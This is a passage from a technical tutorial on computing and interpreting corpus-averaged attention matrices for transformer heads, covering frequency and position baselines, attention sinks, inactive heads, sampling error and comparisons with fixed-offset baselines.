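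This is slow when written as plain loops. A text of 1,024 one-token words has 524,800 query-key pairs in a left-to-right model, so GPT-2's 144 heads need 75.6 million additions. The usual remedy is a scatter-add, which adds a whole array of values to given cells of a table at once. *Weighted Diversified Sampling for Efficient Data-Driven Single-Cell Gene-Gene Interaction Discovery* (2024) uses it to compute pair means for a transformer that reads the genes active in a cell. Wu, Yang and colleagues filled one gene-by-gene table with attention and another with counts, then divided the first by the second. They left out the diagonal, which they took to represent a gene's interaction with itself.

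Unlike a gene, which appears only once per cell in their data, a word like "the" can appear four times in a sentence. In NumPy, `Z[rows, cols] += A` keeps only one of several additions to the same table entry, while `np.add.at` keeps them all. Using `+=` affects common words most, and the resulting table looks normal. A good check is to sum the whole table for one head, which should give the number of query words in the corpus.

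The running totals also need enough precision, which eight-byte numbers provide. In bfloat16, adding 0.001 to a total of 1 leaves it at 1, however many times you add it. Four-byte numbers lose small weights once a total passes 65,536, and the column total for "the" can exceed that in a large corpus.

### Correcting for frequency and position

A common word gets a lot of attention even from a head that ignores words entirely. To correct for this, one can compare each total with what uniform attention would give:

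$$U(a,b) = \sum_{\text{texts}} \;\sum_{i:\, w_i = a} \frac{c_b(i)}{m(i)}, \qquad R(a,b) = \frac{T(a,b)}{U(a,b)}$$

Here $m(i)$ is the number of words available to query $i$, and $c_b(i)$ is how many of them are $b$. The formula assumes one token per word. A ratio of 1 means that $b$ gets as much attention as it would if attention were spread evenly over the available words.

In the example, the first "ate" can attend to 10 words, including itself, and the second to 5. Uniform attention would give "the" a total of 4/10 + 2/5 = 0.8, which equals its actual total, so its ratio is 1. For "cat", the uniform total is 1/10 and the actual total is 0.3, so its ratio is 3. "The" therefore ranked first by mass per query only because it occurred so often.

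For the image models, Wu and colleagues use a simpler version, the share of attention divided by the share of tokens. This works because they measure attention from generated tokens to the input, and every generated token can attend to all of the input. Within ordinary left-to-right text, earlier tokens can receive attention from more tokens than later ones can, so the share of tokens is the wrong baseline.

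As the map of "The dog barked" showed, early tokens gain in such a model because more queries can attend to them. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZipCache*, point to a second reason: the early queries divide their attention among fewer tokens, so each weight tends to be larger. If attention is uniform, the total that position $j$ receives in a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\sum_{i=j}^{n} \frac{1}{i} = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

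For a text of 100 tokens this gives:

| Position | Total received | Queries that can attend to it | Average per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.19 | 100 | 0.052 |
| 10 | 2.36 | 91 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 51 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 |

The first token receives 519 times as much as the last, although the head has no preference. This matters in practice because some programs save memory by discarding or compressing the tokens with the lowest totals. In a maths problem shown by He and colleagues, the question came at the end and its tokens ranked low by total. They fix this by dividing each token's total by the number of queries that can attend to it. *KVpop* (2026), another method for saving memory, offers a similar correction.

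Dividing by the number of queries corrects for only the first of the two effects. In the last column of the table, the first token still gets about five times as much attention per query as the last. The pair mean also divides by a count, so it is inflated for words that tend to open a text. The ratio to uniform attention corrects for both effects.

It does not correct for a head's own position bias, which is strong in real heads. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) averaged the attention of Qwen2.5-7B and a LLaMA-3-8B model on Wikipedia text and found that the weights were highest for the current token and its close neighbours. Models can also learn to give the first token far more attention than the mask alone accounts for. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), small left-to-right models did so even though their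 training data contained no position bias.

A head that always puts all its weight on the previous word gives "New" a weight of 1 when it processes "York" in "New York". If "York" is the 20th word, uniform attention would give "New" a weight of 0.05, so the ratio is 20. This ratio isn't evidence of a strong link between the two words, because the head would have done the same with any other pair of neighbours.

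Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each GPT-2 head's attention connects words with a direct grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. The highest-scoring head, at 42%, attends to the previous token regardless of content. In their corpus, 42% of neighbouring tokens have such a relation, so the head's position preference alone would produce that score.

A baseline that takes distance into account would have caught this. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) subtracts from each weight the head's average weight at the same distance. In models trained on artificial grammars, the remaining weight strongly favoured tokens at the end of a phrase. The same correction works for the average matrix if the head's average weight at distance $i - j$ replaces $1/m(i)$ in the uniform total. This requires a first pass to measure those averages, and different totals for each head. "New" and "York"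 then get a ratio of 1. The uniform baseline is enough to show where a head's attention goes, but the distance baseline is safer for claiming that a head responds to particular words.

Some studies use ranks or matched comparisons instead. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) converts the attention on each gene into a percentile within its cell, then compares known marker genes with the average of 20 sets of matched background genes. Percentiles don't depend on the number of tokens the way raw weights do, but they discard the size of the differences, so a weight of 0.9 and a weight of 0.05 can both rank first in different cells.

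*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much such corrections can change a conclusion. Kendiukhov tested whether attention between genes in the Geneformer model matched known cases of one gene regulating another. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, attention scored 0.66 in one cell type. After Kendiukhov removed what simple properties of the genes, such as their average activity, could predict, the score fell to 0.54, a loss of about 76% of the signal above chance. Simple correlations between genes lost only about 9%. Word frequency could have a similar effect in a word-by-word matrix, though not necessarily by the same percentage.

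### Measures of a whole head

Sometimes the full matrix has more detail than necessary. Vig and Belinkov described each head of GPT-2 small with a few numbers computed from 10,000 sentences of English Wikipedia. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, so their rows no longer sum to 1.

Their first measure is the share from above, with parts of speech in place of words:

$$P_\alpha(\text{tag}) = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(x_j) = \text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

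The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if token $j$ has the tag and 0 otherwise. Nouns received 43% of the attention of head 0 in layer 9 (counting from 0), compared with an average of 21% over all heads. For 13 of the 16 tags, at least one head gave the tag more than double its average share. The five heads that gave the largest share of their attention to proper nouns were all in the last three layers, and the five that gave the largest share to determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four.

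Comparing a head with the other heads is a useful baseline. All of them process the same sentences, so word frequency can't explain why one gives nouns 43% of its attention and another much less. The comparison doesn't rule out the effect of position, however, because a head that attends to the previous word will favour whatever parts of speech tend to come just before other words.

They also computed the share of attention *from* each part of speech. If every row sums to 1, a word's share of outgoing attention is just its frequency, $n(a)/n$, in every head. The measure varies across heads only because they removed the first token, so it mostly reflects how much attention each part of speech gives to the rest of the sentence. They note that in the early layers, where the first token gets little attention, the numbers reduce to frequencies.

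Two choices in similar work can change the results. *Integral Transformer* (2025) groups words into categories such as content words and punctuation, computes averages within each of 1,600 samples, and then averages over the samples. This gives each text the same influence, whereas pooling gives longer texts more. In the "ate" example, pooling gives "the" a pair mean of 0.133, and averaging the two texts' own means gives 0.15. *Integral Transformer* then applies a softmax to the category averages so that they sum to 1. If the averages are ordinary shares, dividing by the total is safer because the softmax shrinks the differences. For example, it turns shares of 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 into 0.317, 0.235, 0.235 and 0.213.

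The remaining measures describe the shape of a head's attention. Mean distance is the average number of tokens between query and key, with each pair counted in proportion to its weight:

$$\bar{D}_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Entropy measures how spread out the attention from one query is:

$$\text{Entropy}_\alpha(x_i) = -\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x) \log \alpha_{ij}(x)$$

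Entropy is 0 if one token gets all the weight. It is highest when all available tokens get equal weight, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of tokens. In the earlier map of "The dog barked", the weights from "barked" are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. Their mean distance is 0.245 × 2 + 0.665 × 1 + 0.090 × 0 = 1.155 tokens. Their entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.83, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.10.

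Mean distance was greatest in GPT-2's deepest layers, but it varied a lot between heads, with a standard deviation of 3.6 tokens. Distance and entropy tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.61), as expected, because a head that spreads its attention evenly also covers distant tokens. Head 1 in layer 5 was an exception, with the greatest mean distance of all, 14.2 tokens, and one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. Attention spread evenly over a 28-token sentence, about the average length in the corpus, has a mean distance of roughly 7. This head concentrates its attention on single words in repeated phrases, and the repetitions are often far apart.

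Variability measures how much a head's attention changes from text to text:

$$\text{Variability}_\alpha = \frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all texts. Suppose a query splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two positions in half of the texts, and 0.1 to 0.9 in the other half. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5, each text differs from them by 0.4 + 0.4, and the variability is 0.8 / 2 = 0.4. A head that depends only on position scores 0. The previous-token head with the 42% score came close, at 0.004.

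Variability therefore helps in interpreting the average matrix. If variability is near 0, any differences between the matrix's rows come from word order rather than the head's response to the words. Vig and Belinkov calculated variability using only the first 10 tokens of each sentence, so that they had enough data at every position.

### Storage

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so a full token-by-token matrix has about 2.5 billion cells per head. Storing each cell's total in eight bytes takes 20 GB per head, or 2.9 TB for all 144 heads. Qwen3-8B, with 151,669 tokens and 1,152 heads, would need over 200 TB. Using whole words as rows and columns doesn't necessarily help, since a large corpus can contain more distinct words than the tokenizer has tokens.

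Most of these cells would be empty. A thousand texts of 1,024 tokens contain 525 million query-key pairs, so even if no pair of tokens occurred twice, about 79% of the cells would stay at 0. Common pairs repeat constantly, so the actual share of empty cells is much larger. Sparse storage saves only the cells that have data, each with its row and column number. All heads with the same mask have data in the same cells, so they can share one list of row and column numbers. With 50 million distinct pairs, GPT-2's 144 heads would need about 58 GB.

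A simpler option is to keep the 5,000 most common words and combine the rest into a single row and column called "other". That gives 25 million cells per head, or 29 GB for GPT-2. The "other" column keeps each row summing to 1 and records how much attention went to rare words.

### Rare pairs and sampling error

The highest pair means in a matrix usually belong to rare pairs, and many are due to chance. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to 1 pair in 100, at random, and 0.01 to the rest, so that the true average is about 0.019 for every pair of words. Of 100,000 word pairs that occur only once, about 1,000 will have a mean of 0.9, so the top 50 will all be there by chance. Nearly all word pairs that occur 1,000 times will have means between 0.01 and 0.03.

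A minimum count removes most of these. There is no standard threshold. *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* excludes cell types with fewer than five usable cells, while *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) requires at least 100 large attention weights per head. Counting documents is better than counting pairs, because pairs from one document are not independent. For example, the six pairs of "ate" and "the" come from only two texts.

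The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of the remaining cells by resampling documents. From a corpus of 1,000 documents, one draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and recomputes the averages. After several hundred repetitions, one reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Resampling single pairs would make the range too narrow, because it treats every "the" in a sentence as independent evidence. To reduce computation, one can split the corpus into, say, 50 blocks of documents, store each block's totals, and resample the blocks.

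With the two "ate" texts, only three combinations are possible:

| Texts drawn | Chance | Pair mean, "the" | Pair mean, "cat" | Mass per query, "the" | Mass per query, "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First twice | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 0.133 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Second twice | 1/4 | 0.200 | none | 0.4 | 0 |

The mass per query for "cat" ranges from 0 to 0.3, which fairly reflects how little data there is. Its pair mean is 0.3 whenever it is defined, which looks perfectly certain only because there is a single observation. The bootstrap can't show uncertainty in a cell that depends on one document, so the minimum count is still needed.

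Searching through many heads and words for the largest value creates a further problem, because some values will be large by luck. Vig, Madani and colleagues looked for heads that favour particular amino acids in TapeBert, a protein model with 144 heads. They tested each result against the amino acid's frequency, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of heads. They also shuffled the weights within each row, which keeps the sizes of the weights but breaks their link to the amino acids, and searched for the best head again. Here are four of the 20 results:

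| Amino acid | Frequency | Share in best head | Share in best head after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proline | 4.6% | 98.3% | 7.6% |
| Cysteine | 1.3% | 83.2% | 9.3% |
| Glutamic acid | 6.9% | 16.2% | 11.8% |
| Glutamine | 3.8% | 7.1% | 9.2% |

The results for proline and cysteine are clear. Glutamine's 7.1% is well above its frequency, and the difference was statistically significant, but shuffled weights gave a higher percentage. Comparing with frequency alone is too weak a test when someone picks the best of 144 heads. Shuffling is easy to add to the algorithm above, as long as the weights in a left-to-right model are shuffled only among the available tokens. Another safeguard is to search for striking cells in one half of the corpus and report their values from the other half.

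None of this shows whether the results would hold for a different kind of text. Vig and Belinkov point out that their Wikipedia sentences all have a similar style and that dialogue or song lyrics might give other patterns. Adding more data of mixed kinds may not help. In all nine comparisons of the gene models that Kendiukhov studied, the top-ranked gene pairs matched known relationships less well with 1,000 cells than with 200. But a score that used the whole ranking improved, so the evidence that more data hurts is mixed. Keeping separate totals for each type of text takes little extra work and makes it possible to check directly whether the results differ.

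A smaller corpus can be enough if it is varied. In the gene study by Wu, Yang and colleagues, 1% of the cells, chosen to differ from each other, gave results comparable to those from the full data.

### Averaging over heads and layers

The simplest way to save space is to average over all heads and layers, as that gene study did before adding up its cells. This makes the matrix 144 times smaller for GPT-2, but it can hide nearly everything a specialized head does. If one head gives a word a weight of 0.9 and the other 143 give it 0.01, the average is 0.016, which a reader can't tell apart from a slight preference shared by all heads.

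Heads often differ widely, and an average can hide this. One GPT-2 head gives 43% of its attention to nouns, while the average across heads is 21%. Kendiukhov scored each of Geneformer's 324 heads on how well its attention matched known gene regulation, and the scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.58.

Averaging over layers also counts attention to different information as attention to the same word, because the vector at that word's position gains information from layer to layer.

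Heads with the same mask have the same counts, so averaging their matrices at the end gives the same result as averaging their maps at the start. If there is room, it is better to save the totals for each head and average later if a summary is needed, because the values for individual heads can't be recovered from their average. A single head's matrix is still an average over contexts, so if the head does several unrelated jobs, its cells will mix them.

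## Attention to first tokens, separators and punctuation

Even a single head's attention matrix can be hard to interpret, because one or two columns may hold most of the weight. In many heads, the first token, a separator or a punctuation mark receives the most attention, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. How an analyst treats these tokens can change which words rank highest by attention.

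### How much attention these tokens receive

In a 2019 study of GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads. In BERT, the separator token, SEP, receives the most attention. It marks the end of each of the two paragraphs in a passage. Clark and colleagues found in 2019 that SEP received over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10. It would get about 1.6% if a head spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens, two of which were SEP. Heads in earlier layers focused on the marker at the start of the text, and those in the deepest layers focused on full stops and commas.

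Newer models show much the same pattern. For *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 15 billion parameters at Alibaba. Overall, 46.7% of its attention went to the first token, and in one layer the share was 83%. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) instead counted the heads that attend strongly to the first token.

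| Model | Measured in | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2019 | Attention to the first token | 57% |
| BERT, layers 6–10 | 2019 | Attention to the separator | over 50% |
| Alibaba test model, 15B | 2025 | Attention to the first token | 46.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 2025 | Heads that give the start marker at least 0.8 on average | 78% |
| LLaMA-style test model, 7B | 2026 | Heads with a first-token sink | 46% |

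The head counts follow a method from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. It averages the weight on the first token over all queries in a text, then counts the heads whose average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{\text{number of heads}} \sum_{\text{heads}} \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{i1} > \epsilon\right]$$

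The share of heads counted depends heavily on the threshold. With $\epsilon$ = 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, Gu and colleagues counted 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B. With $\epsilon$ = 0.8, Barbero and colleagues counted 46% in the closely related LLaMA 3.1 8B. They also write that almost 80% of the *attention* in LLaMA 3.1 405B goes to the start marker, but their measurement is the share of heads. If 78% of heads give the marker at least 0.8 of their attention, the marker receives at least 63% of all attention.

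Comparing the first token's average attention with 1/n overstates how far it exceeds an even split in a left-to-right head. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) leaves out the first query, which can only attend to itself, and compares the average over the remaining queries with 1/n. For a text of 160 tokens, it calls an average of 0.5 roughly eighty times an even split. But because of the position effect described earlier, a left-to-right head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average of about 0.029, so 0.5 is only about 17 times an even split.

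In most left-to-right models, the sink depends on position and hardly at all on the word. Sun and colleagues put nearly every vocabulary item of seven LLaMA and Qwen models at the start of a text. Over 98% of the items developed the extreme values that usually accompany a sink, and in Qwen3-8B, from 2025, 99.93% did. The items rarely developed these values at later positions.

In a matrix sorted by word, attention to the first token inflates the values for words that often open texts. Suppose a head gives 57% of its attention to the first token, and a quarter of the texts open with "the". The mass per query for "the" is at least 0.14, even if the head gives no attention to any other "the" in the corpus.

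### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

The usual explanation starts from the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 for every query token, even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. For example, one BERT head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs. Most words aren't direct objects, and Clark and colleagues observed that in this head, words other than nouns mostly attend to the separator. They suggest that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. This requires the separator to have a small value vector, so that a large weight on it adds little.

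Barbero and colleagues describe a similar head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the start marker. In their example, the start marker has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

Clark and colleagues also considered the explanation that the separator collects information about the whole passage for other heads to use. If so, it should attend broadly to the passage, but in the heads in question, over 90% of its attention went to itself and the other separator.

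The main test in "What Does BERT Look At?" used gradients to calculate how much BERT's training loss would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to the separator also becomes high, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small. Giving the separator slightly more or less weight would therefore barely affect BERT's predictions.

This supports the no-op reading, with two reservations. From the formula for a head's output $o_i$, the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is

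$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i} \cdot W_O v_j$$

The gradient with respect to a token's attention weight tends to be small when the token's value vector $v_j$ is small, so small gradients and small value vectors aren't independent evidence. The gradient also measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but in a softmax, any weight taken off the separator goes to other tokens, which may have large value vectors.

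Small gradients thus don't show that a model can do without its sink. Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens of a long text. As Rizwan and colleagues recount, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four of them fixed the problem. If a head has 0.95 of its weight on the sink, removing the sink multiplies every other weight by 20, so a head that was adding almost nothing now adds a lot.

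### Where later accounts disagree

Most researchers accept that the softmax partly explains attention sinks. They disagree about what sinks contribute, why training produces them and which parts of the model they depend on.

Gu and colleagues trained small LLaMA-style models and saw attention sinks appear between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. Sinks were weaker with low learning rates and absent with too little training data. They did not depend on meaningful text, since 91% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B still had a sink when the input was random tokens.

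When the input was one token repeated, the share of heads with sinks fell to 0. If all value vectors are equal, their weighted average is the same whatever the weights, so every position, including the first, ends up with the same vector. But GPT-2 XL, which adds a different vector at each position, kept its sinks in 62% of heads. Gu and colleagues conclude that the first token acts like a bias on the keys, which stores surplus attention and adds little to the output.

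*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 200 studies, describes evidence that the sink does add something, but that its contribution is almost identical across query tokens and texts. When researchers trained a GPT-2 model with an explicit bias of this kind, the sinks disappeared. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) also describes the contribution as a shared bias. For someone reading an average matrix, the two views have similar consequences, because a contribution that is the same for every text can't by itself explain why the model treated two texts differently.

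Every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks help prevent this, because a head that attends to the sink mixes very little. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further to other tokens without the start marker.

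If sinks prevent over-mixing, larger models and longer training texts should produce more of them. The sink rate in LLaMA 3.1 rises with size, from 46% at 8 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. Barbero and colleagues found essentially no sinks in 120-million-parameter models trained on texts of 128 tokens, but many in those trained on longer texts.

Sun and colleagues got a different result with 7-billion-parameter models. Raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens hardly changed the sink rate (42% and 46%). But training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 lowered it to 13%, and training only on those at positions 2,048 to 4,096 lowered it to 1.2%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads that specialize in nearby words, because the sink absorbs weight that would otherwise go to distant ones.

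Both sets of results can be right, because the experiments differ in model size and amount of training, and Sun and colleagues did not test texts as short as 128 tokens. But over-mixing alone does not easily explain the 1.2% figure, because sinks should then be most necessary in a model trained to predict only from long contexts.

Researchers also disagree about why sink tokens develop extreme values. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, while later tokens average over many value vectors, so their results vary less. Later parts of the network then amplify this difference until a sink forms. Li and colleagues could create sinks at any position by changing the mask or increasing the variance of a chosen token.

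That shows that the mechanism can produce sinks, but sinks seem to form in other ways too. When Sun and colleagues changed how their model normalizes its vectors, the largest values fell from 3,818 to 92, but 42% of heads still had a sink. In one of Qiu and colleagues' models, the largest values fell from 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 30% of the attention.

Sinks also occur away from the first token. Sun and colleagues found that full stops and line breaks can attend mostly to themselves in early layers, much like a first token. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, models whose mask lets every token attend to a block of opening tokens developed sinks on that whole block. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) concerns diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Sinks in these models move around and often fall on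 mask tokens or white space, so dropping position 1 would miss them.

### Models designed to have weaker sinks

Relaxing the rule that weights must sum to 1 weakens sinks, which supports the idea that the rule causes them. One method adds 1 to the softmax's denominator, which is equivalent to fixing $b$ at 0 in gpt-oss's sink term. Su and colleagues report that this cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which computes each weight separately, so the weights have no fixed total. They found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

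Qiu and colleagues kept the softmax and added a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the query token's vector. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and from 83% to 4% in the layer with the strongest sink. Perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. The first token still received 30% of the attention when all heads shared the same gate values, and 36% when the gate didn't depend on the text. Apparently, a head can do without a sink only if it has its own way to reduce its output for particular tokens.

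Sun and colleagues confirmed this in their 7-billion-parameter model, where a gate lowered the sink rate from 46% to 4.5%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in models of about 1 million parameters, but a failure at such a small scale casts little doubt on the other two results. Su and colleagues report that Qwen3-Next uses gates and that MiMo-V2-Flash has a learned sink term like the one in gpt-oss. Kimi K3 has gates in its full-attention layers, but Rizwan and colleagues note that its technical report gives no sink measurements.

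Gates make attention maps look cleaner but not necessarily easier to interpret. In an ungated model, a large weight on the sink is a hint that the head is adding little. With gating, a head might give "dog" a weight of 0.9 but have a gate value of 0.02, so "dog" contributes only 0.018 times its value vector. The average gate value in Qiu and colleagues' model was 0.116. The attention map doesn't contain the gate values, so anyone who extracts weights from such a model should save them too.

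### Inactive heads

A head that puts nearly all of its weight on a sink appears to do nothing. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such heads are inactive by setting their outputs to zero and checking whether the model got worse. They did this for 14 models from the LLaMA, OLMo and Qwen families.

One study compared 12 scores for identifying inactive heads. Of the six basic scores, two use attention weights (the average weight on the first token, and entropy), two use the size of the value vectors, and two use the size of the head's output. The other six are the same scores divided by the layer's average. For each input, the researchers zeroed the heads that a score marked as inactive and had the model answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

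On average, 12.2% of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Selecting heads by their weight on the first token, the standard measure, identified only 4.6%. The gap was widest in the OLMo models, with 19.5% against 1.5% in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. The size of a head's output relative to its layer was the best score in most of the 14 models, although first-token weight did slightly better than all the others in three.

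The 12.2% is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. It also doesn't mean that 12% of heads could be removed permanently, since the selected heads change with every input.

Another weakness of first-token weight is that its scale shifts between datasets. To mark 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct as inactive, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. For relative output size, the thresholds were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435 on PIQA.

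A high average attention to the sink is a poor reason to leave a head out of an analysis. The apostrophe head in Gemma, for example, attends to the start marker almost all the time, and its function is visible in the few cases where it attends to other tokens.

### How to treat the sink in an average

Take a head with two query tokens and three key tokens: the first token, x and y. The rows of weights are (0.95, 0.04, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.18, 0.72). Here are four ways to average them:

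| Treatment | First token | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.525 | 0.11 | 0.365 |
| Drop the first token, rescale each row to sum to 1, then average | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drop the first token, average, then rescale | – | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| As in the second row, but skip queries with over 0.9 on the first token | – | 0.20 | 0.80 |

With everything kept, y gets over three times as much attention as x. Rescaling each row to sum to 1 first gives x and y equal attention, because the first query's 0.04 and 0.01 become 0.8 and 0.2. As with learned sink terms, rescaling gives a row with a very small total as much influence as a row with a large one.

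Averaging before rescaling, or pooling, avoids this. If $r_i$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to tokens other than the sink, and $p_i(b)$ is the share of that weight that goes to word $b$, the pooled share is

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i \, p_i(b)}{\sum_i r_i}$$

For x, this is (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.2) / 0.95 = 0.23. Each query counts in proportion to the attention it gave to the rest of the text.

Vig and Belinkov used pooling to compute their shares by part of speech. Entropy needs rows that sum to 1, so to measure it they rescaled each row and skipped queries with over 90% of their attention on the first token, as in the last line of the table. This is reasonable for such a measure, but the cutoff is arbitrary, since it excludes a query with 0.91 on the first token but counts one with 0.89 in full.

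For an average attention matrix, the best default is to keep everything and give the sink its own column. The first token should go into a column called "first token", whatever word it is, so that it doesn't inflate the column for "the". In a left-to-right model, the first token should not count as a query, because its only possible weight is 1 on itself. The pooled version then follows from the saved totals:

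$$M'(a,b) = \frac{T(a,b)}{n(a) - T(a,\text{sink})}$$

Rescaling each row after removing the sink is useful for comparing words, as long as the sink's share appears next to each row. If 97% of a row's attention went to the sink, the rescaled row describes only the remaining 3%. The rescaled values can't be recovered from the totals, and they are rarely useful for studying a head. If the matrix also includes ratios to uniform attention, the uniform head needs to exclude the first token too.

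Finding the other sinks takes some judgement. Su and colleagues describe a rule that marks a token as a sink if its column total is more than some multiple of the average column total, and one study set that multiple at 1,000. Since each row sums to 1, the average column total is also 1, so no token in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer could qualify under that setting. A more practical test is to shuffle the tokens after the first and run the model again. If full stops keep their share of a head's attention after shuffling, the head probably isn't using them to follow the sentence. Their column should still stay in the matrix, because another head's attention to full stops may be useful.

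Sinks also affect measures of attention distance. For the 101st token, a first-token sink looks like strong attention to a word 100 tokens back, so an analysis by distance should leave out the first token or report it separately.

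## Reading the matrix: what a head does across a corpus

Once the sinks have their own columns, we can use the rest of the matrix to form a hypothesis about what a head does. The matrix alone can't confirm it, because heads that follow quite different rules can produce the same averages.

### From a ranking to a hypothesis

A finished matrix has too many cells to read one by one, so a good start is to list the words that attend most strongly as queries and those that receive the most attention as keys. The query list should leave out attention to sinks, since otherwise every row has the same total. Anthropic's HeadVis shows both lists for each head. For one head in the middle layers of Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found mostly places in both lists, along with some people and team names. The head probably has something to do with places, but the lists don't show which places attend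 to which, or why.

The next step is to read the texts behind the large cells. Vig and Belinkov ranked Wikipedia sentences by the largest single weight that a GPT-2 head gave in each. In the top sentences for head 10 in layer 10, acronyms such as "BWA" attended to the phrase they stand for, "Baptist World Alliance". Head 2 in layer 11 linked commas to the place name before them, as in "Marietta, Georgia".

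An average matrix would show the second pattern as a row for the comma containing many place names. The first pattern probably wouldn't appear, because each acronym has its own cells and most acronyms are too rare for those cells to pass a minimum count.

Sampling a word pair's occurrences at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, gives a fairer picture of what a head does than reading only the sentences with the largest weights, because the sample reflects where the cell's total came from. It also helps to read some texts in which both words occur but the weight is close to 0, since a hypothesis about the head has to explain those too.

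### Checking against position

Much of a head's attention depends on where words are. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B into categories, using passages from four novels. Excluding sinks, about half of the attention went to the current token and the 64 before it. Similarly, the GPT-2 head that best matched grammatical relations attends mostly to the previous token. Any claim that a head follows grammar therefore needs a comparison with a rule that uses position alone.

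Clark and colleagues made this comparison for BERT, using newspaper articles with grammatical labels. For each word, they took the other word with the highest attention weight as the head's prediction. They compared these predictions with those from a fixed offset, such as "always choose the word two places to the left", and used the best offset for each relation.

| Word and its correct target | Best head | Best fixed offset |
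|---|---|---|
| Particle to verb ("up" to "gave") | 99.1% | 91.4% |
| Determiner to noun ("the" to "dog") | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to verb ("apple" to "ate") | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary to verb ("was" to "eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Noun modifier to noun ("stock" to "market") | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | 34.5% | 26.3% |

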